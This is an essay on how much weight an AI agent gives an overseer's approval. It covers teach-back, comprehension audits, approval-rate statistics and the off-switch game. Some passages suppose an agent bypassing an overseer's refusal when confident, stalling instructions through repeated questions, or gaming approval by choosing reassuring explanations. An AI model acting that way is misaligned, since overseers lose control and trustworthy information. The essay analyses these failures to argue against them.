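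A teach-back can be accurate and still hide a mistake. In *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, a doctor recalls telling a patient with diabetes to add a second drug, metformin, to the glipizide they already took. Three months later, the patient's blood sugar was still high. The patient had stopped taking glipizide, thinking the doctor wanted this. The doctor believed teach-back could have helped, and it might have, but a patient who said "I take metformin twice a day" would have repeated the new instruction correctly without revealing the mistake. Asking which drugs the patient would be taking from now on would have been safer.

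Similarly, an overseer could correctly say "you're turning it off because of the audit" while still thinking that the job makes backups, so the agent would have to ask what the job does. Asking a few minutes later might also help, because people who summarise a text after a delay can rely less on their memory of its wording.

In Delft, a teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds, on top of a conversation that averaged 3 minutes 11 seconds. It is also more likely to embarrass the listener than a specific question, because they have to use their own words and may realize halfway through that they can't explain.

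### Predicting a new case

Memory is less help with a prediction, because the agent never mentioned what would happen if the job stayed off for three months.

Listeners who don't understand can still predict correctly by luck, especially when there are only two possible answers. Suppose half of listeners understand and always predict correctly, while the other half guess. Half of the guessers get a single yes-or-no prediction right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5, or 2, and a correct prediction raises the probability of understanding from 50% to 67%. Only one guesser in 16 gets four such predictions right, so the ratio for four correct predictions is 16, which raises the probability from 50% to 94%.

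But mistaken people reason from their wrong idea rather than guess, so they will be right whenever it happens to give the right answer. The overseer who thinks the job makes backups can correctly predict that it won't run tonight, that it won't run tomorrow, and that the auditors will find their records next week. Even ten predictions like these wouldn't reveal the mistake. Asking "Will we use more storage or less?" probably would, because an overseer who expects fewer backup copies would answer "less."

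Asking for the reason also helps, because some people in the heatmap experiment predicted the AI's decisions accurately while naming the wrong rule. The agent could also ask the overseer to predict their own decision, with a question like "What would make you want to leave the job on?" Someone who understands might say they would leave it on if the auditors already had a copy, while someone who thinks the job makes backups might say they would do so if there were no other backups.

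A good prediction question takes effort to write and a minute or so to answer. It also feels more like a test than "could you put that in your own words?"

More seriously, the agent needs to know the right answer. The overseer is there partly to catch the agent's mistakes, but an agent that has misunderstood the clean-up job will mark a correct prediction wrong. When the two disagree, one of them is mistaken, but the disagreement doesn't show which. This is a good reason to have somebody else do the checking now and then.

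### An unaided oral examination

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose independent oral examinations for the people who build advanced AI systems. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and the authors worry that the staff who approve it no longer understand it. A *comprehension audit* would work roughly like this:

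1. Independent auditors, ideally from outside the company, choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained.
2. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the team answers open questions and follow-ups. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.
4. The auditors grade the team's understanding. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer.
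5. If the team fails, it pauses development of that work, and the company pauses any release that depends on it, until the team has fixed the gap. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything.

Nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field as a whole understands.

Follow-up questions are the main strength of the method. In an invented example, a team lead fluently describes a system that tests many versions of a model and promotes the best. The auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, and the lead says the system leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the system instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and the lead doesn't know whether one ever has. The team fails the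 audit, although its first answers were good and someone had reviewed every code change.

In the other example, an engineer admits to not knowing why a test score jumped, and still passes the audit because the engineer can list the plausible causes and explain the decision to move on. Some of the reasoning is wrong, but the auditors are testing whether people understand their work, not whether every judgement was sound.

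An examiner from another team would ask the overseer how the clean-up job chooses what to delete. An overseer who thinks the job makes backups might bluff with "the oldest ones". Good follow-ups would be to ask "The oldest what?" and to ask to see the settings.

A team could still pass without understanding the work. It could cram, which is why the notice is short and the auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. A confident speaker could also impress an auditor who doesn't know the subject well. Auditors could also fail a team that does understand, and Bodkin and colleagues tell them to allow for anxiety and for people speaking a second language.

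These audits are only a proposal, and the authors list the lack of real-world experience as a limitation. They suggest starting with about 22 audits over three months. They estimate this would take auditors 1,000 hours and company staff 150, not counting the time to bring the auditors in and give them access. Two auditors would separately grade each team, and one criterion for success is that they agree at least 90% of the time.

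If the pilot found few gaps, that could mean staff understand their work or that the audits miss what staff don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot couldn't distinguish between these. To find out, researchers could secretly include in the audits some people who had only spent an evening reading about the work. The share of them who passed would give P(pass given not understood), the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

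Given what each audit requires, auditors can examine only a sample. If a quarter of a company's work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one piece in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Questioning an overseer about a sample of past approvals would likewise show how carefully they approve requests in general, but probably too late to save any records.

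### Is it insulting to test an overseer?

An overseer who has run databases for ten years may not want a machine to quiz them about a clean-up job. Patients in one study in the emergency-department review also found teach-back "condescending". In *Enhancing communication skills for telehealth*, which describes how the Australian helpline introduced the method, a nurse thought that a caller who couldn't restate the advice felt embarrassed and "put on the spot". But teach-back is most useful when a caller can't restate the advice. Another nurse was astonished to find that a caller couldn't recall a single word, and would not have learned this from a yes.

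Explainers too find it awkward to ask people to explain what they were told. Many of the helpline nurses struggled to find wording that felt natural. According to *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, only 17% of the trainee hospital doctors in a 2021 survey said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

The usual advice is to put the burden on the explainer. Instead of "tell me what I just told you", which one of the interviewed experts gave as an example of sounding condescending, Morony and colleagues suggest beginning with "I want to make sure I have explained everything correctly". An agent could say:

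- "I want to check that I explained this properly. What do you expect to happen to the old records while the job is off?"
- "I may have left something out. How would you describe this change to a colleague?"
- "I didn't say how long the job would stay off. What were you assuming?"

The evidence that such wording works is weak, because none of these studies compared one wording with another. In the helpline trial, which described teach-back in these terms, callers who had trouble reading health information seemed to feel more listened to when nurses used it. Their odds of giving the top rating were 2.3 times as high, but the 95% interval runs from 0.98 to 5.42, so the difference could be due to chance.

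The wording is at least true, because the agent's message did leave out how long the job would stay off. A doctor may not like admitting to a poor explanation, but an agent has no reputation for cleverness to protect in front of the overseer.

At the Delft average of 1 minute 39 seconds, forty teach-backs would take 66 minutes, while forty specific questions would take ten minutes if each took 15 seconds. An overseer who gets tired of these checks could paste each question into a chatbot and send back its answer, which would defeat every check except the one that must be answered without help.

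Occasional checks might still improve the unchecked approvals. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them, and they expect the prospect of an audit to have the same effect. An overseer who knows that the agent sometimes asks what will happen to the old records has a reason to think about that before saying yes.

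## How much weight should an AI give an overseer's assent?

An agent can't reasonably quiz its overseer about all forty requests, but if it never asks anything, it will learn little about what the overseer understands. How much it should rely on a yes depends on what it uses the yes for. When the overseer answers "makes sense, go ahead", the agent could treat the reply as permission to switch off the clean-up job, as evidence that the overseer understands the plan, or as evidence that the plan is good. The reply can be enough for permission and still provide almost no evidence about the plan.

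### Permission, comprehension and a good plan

The company gave the overseer authority over its databases, and the overseer uses that authority by saying "go ahead", whether or not they understood the explanation. If an overseer had to pass a test before their permission counted, the agent would be deciding whose instructions to obey.

Permission covers only what the overseer approved, so an overseer who replies "fine, skip it tonight" has approved skipping the job for one night. If the agent knows that the overseer has misread the plan, it can't treat that reply as permission to disable the job permanently.

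The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an overseer's yes supports the claim that they understood the plan. It doesn't measure whether the plan is good, because someone can understand a bad plan and approve it, or misunderstand a good one. A yes is most informative about the plan's quality when the overseer knows things the agent doesn't, such as what the company has promised its customers. If everything the overseer knows about the plan came from the agent's message, their yes mostly reflects the agent's own opinion.

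*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly divides human oversight into monitoring, which requires knowing what the system is doing and what is likely to follow, and intervention, which requires the power to stop or change the system. An overseer can easily have this power without the knowledge that monitoring requires.

### How often people approve agents' requests

People approve nearly everything that coding agents ask to do. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission prompts its coding agent shows before running a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites an earlier figure of 93%. In the study's own survey, 47.7% of respondents believed they read the prompts carefully and 33.6% said they skimmed them. One participant said, "There's no way that I can actually go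 through all the permission requests".

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. To find out how people respond to an unsafe one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

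These figures show that approval is weak evidence that an *action* is good. Testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so even if people approved every safe one, approval would be only 1.16 times (1 / 0.864) as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one. Late in a session, it would be at most 1.05 times as likely. A refusal is stronger evidence. Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while users refuse about 3% of prompts in general, so refusal is roughly 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a typical prompt. This comparison is loose because the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than users did.

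Users are much choosier about plans, rejecting 39% of those that the same agent submits for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission prompt often shows just a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The 39% shows that people will say no when a request gives them something to judge, but not that they catch bad plans, since they may reject a plan because they would like something slightly different.

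### An estimate for comprehension

None of those figures measures whether anyone understood. The heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, in which people predicted an AI's decisions about 20 curves, comes closer to supplying both halves of the ratio. Suppose we say that a person understood if they predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, which someone guessing at random would manage less than 1% of the time. The estimate then goes like this:

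1. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, nobody reached 16, yet about 38% of the 98 people claimed to understand. This is an estimate of P(yes given not understood).
2. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 28 of the 51 people fell short of 16. If 38% of them also claimed to understand, they gave about 11 false yeses.
3. That group gave 30 yeses in all, which leaves about 19 for the 23 people who did reach 16. So about 84% of those who understood said so.
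4. The ratio is 0.84 / 0.38, or about 2.2, which raises the probability of understanding from 50% to about 69%.

A yes with a ratio of 2.2 is much stronger evidence than a yes to the police caution, where the ratio was at most about 1.04. But the second step uses a false-yes rate from people who saw worse heatmaps, and the published figures don't show how many of the 28 who failed said yes. Seeing a correct heatmap may have made even them more confident. If half of them claimed to understand, the ratio falls to 1.4 and the probability to 58%. The highest possible ratio is 4, which gives a probability of 80% and requires that all 23 who understood said yes and only seven others did.

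The estimate also holds only for explanations that are entirely right. When 85% of the area the heatmap marked was correct, some people still predicted well, but their ratings were almost unrelated to their accuracy. An agent can't tell which of its own explanations are slightly wrong, so it can't tell which yeses to give even a ratio of 2.2.

A yes is probably weaker evidence in real conversations. The participants answered anonymously and could choose a neutral option. More of them would say yes to someone who had just spent ten minutes explaining. Most of those who understood were already saying yes, so the extra yeses would come mainly from those who didn't understand. If half of the people in each group who would otherwise have held back said yes, the rate would rise from 84% to 92% among those who understood and from 38% to 69% among those who didn't. The ratio of the two rates would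 drop to 1.3, and a yes would raise the probability of understanding from 50% to only 57%.

An overseer who types a reply to an agent is under less social pressure than a listener in conversation. But they usually have to approve or not, with no neutral option, and they have other requests to get through.

### Why five yeses are not five pieces of evidence

If each yes had a likelihood ratio of 2.2 and all of them were independent, five would have a combined ratio of about 52 and raise the probability that the overseer understands from 50% to 98%. An agent could collect five yeses by asking whether the plan is clear, whether the reason makes sense, whether the overseer has enough detail, and so on.

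Baer and colleagues asked five such questions, about understanding and other qualities such as completeness. The answers correlated far more strongly with each other (.65 to .83) than with how well people predicted the AI's decisions. Someone who felt good about the explanation tended to rate everything about it highly, so the five answers provided little more information than one.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a rule for combining evidence from several checks that doesn't require the checks to be independent. They consider a person who checks an AI's claim step by step, but the arithmetic also works when an agent checks a person's claim. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/q, where q is the highest chance that the check would pass a false claim, given everything so far. If a mistaken person would pass each check only half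 the time, whatever came before, each pass doubles the evidence, and five passes multiply it by 32. Answers that only clarify something don't count.

An overseer who wrongly thinks the clean-up job makes backups, and has already said yes four times, will almost certainly say yes again. If the chance is 95%, a fifth yes multiplies the odds that the overseer understands the job by at most 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. Asking what will happen to the old records would give better evidence than all five yeses, because an overseer with this misunderstanding would probably answer incorrectly.

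Asking five people instead of one helps less than it seems to. If the agent's message doesn't mention the customer data, all five can approve the plan without thinking of that data.

### What happens if the agent is rewarded for a yes

Rewarding an agent for obtaining assent, as training on human approval can do, may make each yes weaker evidence. Suppose the agent can explain the clean-up plan in two ways:

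| | Plain explanation | Reassuring explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers who understand it | 50% | 40% |
| Yeses from those who understand | 84% | 95% |
| Yeses from those who don't | 38% | 80% |
| Yeses overall | 61% | 86% |
| Chance that an overseer who says yes has understood | 69% | 44% |

The figures for the reassuring version are invented. An agent rewarded when people say yes would choose that version, even though fewer people understand it and no one intended to deceive them.

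Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes an agent that aims for its supervisor's approval as having learned what the supervisor will approve instead of how to do the task. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Lumbroso expects the damage to grow when agents supervise other agents, because each agent aims at what the next one up will approve, and the errors accumulate on the way to the human at the top.

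An agent rewarded when its overseer passes a comprehension check could learn to ask easier questions, or to put the answer in the question, without improving the overseer's understanding. It would be safer to have someone else choose some of the questions, and not to reward the agent when the overseer says yes or passes.

### When is a check worth the trouble?

Even a weak yes is enough when little can go wrong. The agent can compare what a check costs with what it is likely to save:

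expected saving = P(misunderstood) × P(check catches it) × loss if nobody catches it

Suppose a check takes 2 units of the overseer's time and patience and catches 85% of misunderstandings. After a yes with a ratio of 2.2, the chance that the overseer misunderstood is 31%. If a misunderstanding would cause a loss of 100 units, the check saves an expected 0.31 × 0.85 × 100, or about 26 units, so it is well worth making. If the loss would be 1 unit, the expected saving is about 0.3, and the agent should proceed without the check. The check breaks even when the loss is about 7.6 units.

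The table shows how the saving changes with the strength of the yes.

| Chance that the overseer understood | Saving if the loss is 1 | If it is 10 | If it is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the yes says nothing) | 0.4 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 57% (ratio of 1.3) | 0.4 | 3.7 | 37 |
| 69% (ratio of 2.2) | 0.3 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 80% (ratio of 4) | 0.2 | 1.7 | 17 |

The agent rarely needs to know the exact ratio. With 100 units at stake, the check is worth doing in every row, and would be until the agent was about 98% sure that the overseer had understood. With 1 unit at stake, it is never worth doing. The strength of the yes changes the decision only in the middle column, where the best possible yes makes the check unnecessary.

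A catch rate of 85% may be optimistic. When researchers phoned patients from the Delft emergency department days later, the share with an incomplete understanding was only about a third lower with teach-back than without it. Even a check that caught a third of misunderstandings would save about 10 units when 100 were at stake.

The burden of a check is harder to estimate, because every question leaves the overseer with less attention for the next. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), consent fatigue may make additional prompts less effective. This favours saving checks for the few requests that matter. Suppose four of the overseer's forty requests carry a loss of 100 and the rest a loss of 1. Checking only those four takes effort equivalent to 8 units of loss and prevents about 105. Checking all forty takes effort equivalent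 to 80 and prevents about 115, even before the overseer gets tired.

The agent has to know which four they are, and this may be the weakest part of the method. An agent that has overlooked the customer data will treat the clean-up job as a minor change. The company can reduce the risk by deciding in advance that some kinds of action always need a check, such as anything that permanently deletes data or stops a legally required deletion.

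### Would the agent discount a no as well?

The most serious objection to giving an overseer's yes less weight is that an agent might apply the same reasoning to a no. If the overseer doesn't understand the clean-up job, their refusal could come from the same confusion as their approval, and an agent that thinks its overseer is incompetent may see no reason to follow either.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the objection a mathematical form. It models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. If the human always makes the right choice, letting them decide is never worse for the robot than the other two options, whatever it believes about the action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that this can fail, because a robot that is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the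 human is irrational has less incentive to let the human switch it off.

Here is an example with numbers. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is good, which would be worth 10 units, and a 20% chance that it is bad, which would cost 20. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 units on average. Now suppose it asks an overseer who is as careless as Anthropic's testers, approving 97% of good plans and 86.4% of bad ones:

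0.8 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 20 ≈ 4.3

Asking is still slightly better than acting alone. If the overseer approved every plan, the value of asking would fall to 4, the same as not asking, so mistaken approvals never give the agent a reason to bypass its overseer. Only wrong refusals can do that. In this example, bypassing the overseer would have the higher calculated value if the overseer refused more than about 7% of good plans.

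This answers part of the objection, because evidence that people say yes too easily doesn't show that they also say no too easily. Most of the research on false yeses suggests that people are too reluctant to say no. Tutored students who said they didn't understand were, if anything, the better students, and people refuse dangerous commands more often than ordinary ones.

An agent that is 80% sure of its plan may expect to do better by obeying an overseer's refusals. But if it were 99% sure, the same overseer's occasional wrong refusals would outweigh the benefit of catching bad plans, and the agent would expect to do better by acting alone. The overseer is there to check the agent's judgment, including that 99% estimate, and an agent with a badly mistaken plan could be just as sure. Whether the agent obeys a refusal therefore can't depend on its own estimate of who is right.

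### An asymmetric rule

An overseer's assent gives permission, but it is weak evidence that the overseer understood. This suggests that an agent unsure of the overseer's understanding may add a check, narrow the action or delay it, but it still needs permission to act and must accept a refusal.

After a quick "makes sense, go ahead", the agent could ask what the overseer expects to happen to the old records. It could skip only tonight's run, which protects the auditors' records and leaves the longer decision for the morning. If the change can wait, it could also hold off until the overseer has time to read the message properly. It must not go ahead without the overseer on the grounds that someone who doesn't understand the job has no real opinion about it. If the overseer says no, the agent stops at once, without requiring them to explain the plan back first.

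Following the rule can do harm. Suppose the overseer thinks the job makes backups and refuses to let the agent switch it off. The agent may explain the mistake and ask the overseer to reconsider, or tell another person who has authority over the job, but it must not switch the job off itself. Sometimes the agent will be right and the job will still run that night, permanently deleting records the auditors need. The company accepts that loss because an agent that overrides refusals whenever it is sure will also override them when it is mistaken.

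An agent that keeps asking questions instead of acting has in effect refused the instruction, and it could use doubts about the overseer's comprehension to stall instructions it disagrees with. The checks therefore need a limit. If the overseer answers a question, is told plainly what the agent thinks they may have missed, and still says to go ahead, doubts about comprehension no longer justify holding back. The company should also record when the agent asks, to show whether it questions its overseer more when it dislikes the answer. Repeated asking is a danger after a refusal too, because the overseer may say yes only to make the agent stop.

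Bodkin and colleagues would go further than this rule. Under their comprehension audits, failing to show understanding suspends permission, but independent people make that judgement, with a right of appeal, and the AI whose work is in question has no say in it. A company could, without contradiction, let auditors suspend an overseer's authority while forbidding the agent to do so.

Others may object to having a fixed rule. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its AI to behave, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, partly because rules can fail in situations that nobody anticipated. That is a good argument about when to add a check, since no list can cover every request, but a weaker one about refusals, where the agent's judgement is in doubt.

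### Does oversight need comprehension at all?

The rule assumes that an overseer's comprehension is worth some effort, but recent papers differ on how much comprehension oversight requires. Bodkin and colleagues write that approving AI-written output without comprehension is "meaningless". Part of their evidence is a study of code changes in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for the others. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. We would expect this pattern if approvals continued while reviewers paid less attention. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because comments per line could also fall if code became cleaner or wordier.

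Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that putting a person in the loop achieves little unless that person can see for themselves what the system is doing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without genuine judgement, is not an overseer, and that someone who monitors a system well without approving each step may provide better oversight.

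Lumbroso asks for less, holding that a one-word approval can be fine if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given regardless of the content, and proposes that every consequential decision be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. For the clean-up job, the record might include, "If the auditors already have a copy, leave the job on." A second reader then predicts from the record what the agent would do if that fact changed, and someone reruns the agent with the change to check the prediction.

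Nobody has run this test yet, and writing the conditions is harder than it sounds. Lumbroso audited ten conditions from real use and found that all of them described the consequences of a mistake instead of what would change the decision.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a person can have good grounds for accepting an AI's claim without knowing how the AI reached it. In their main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two places at once, then repeatedly draws one at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw has a known chance of finding it, however persuasive the AI is, so the organiser can justifiably accept the claim after enough passed checks.

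If there are 100 requirements, the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, and the chance of accepting a false claim can be at most 5%, a claim must pass more than 300 checks before it is accepted. Every extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail through human error. No one has yet tested whether people can do such checks reliably.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another's answers, without the prescribed checks. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any change, so it was about 4.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was slight evidence that an answer was *wrong*. This may be because it didn't know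 enough to ask good questions, which is also a risk for a human overseer.

Automated checks can sometimes replace an overseer's review. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, an automated reviewer blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. For routine commands, a good filter looks safer than a person clicking through prompts, and the person's comprehension hardly matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people needn't review every action or understand every computation, as long as limits on what a system may do keep the consequences within bounds that people can assess. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the clean-up job may well be one.

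*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on AI in university mathematics, suggests distinguishing bounded checks from unbounded ones. Where a bounded check exists, checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. Unbounded checks need real competence, often in the cases where an AI's errors are hardest to see. A database query can answer the bounded question of whether tonight's run would delete any record on the auditors' list, but whether anything else depends on the job is an unbounded question.

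Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) raise a further difficulty in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Reaching the right verdict on a claim doesn't determine what else the overseer comes to believe along the way. An agent could prove that the audit records are safe and still leave the overseer with the impression that nothing else is at risk.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "comprehension" to mean different things. The conference organiser doesn't know how the AI built the schedule, but couldn't have written the list of requirements without knowing what a conflict is and why it matters. Similarly, an overseer doesn't need to know how the clean-up job's code works, and a query can confirm that the auditors' records are safe. But the query passes whether or not the company has promised to delete its customers' data, so somebody has to understand the job well enough to ask about that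 promise too.
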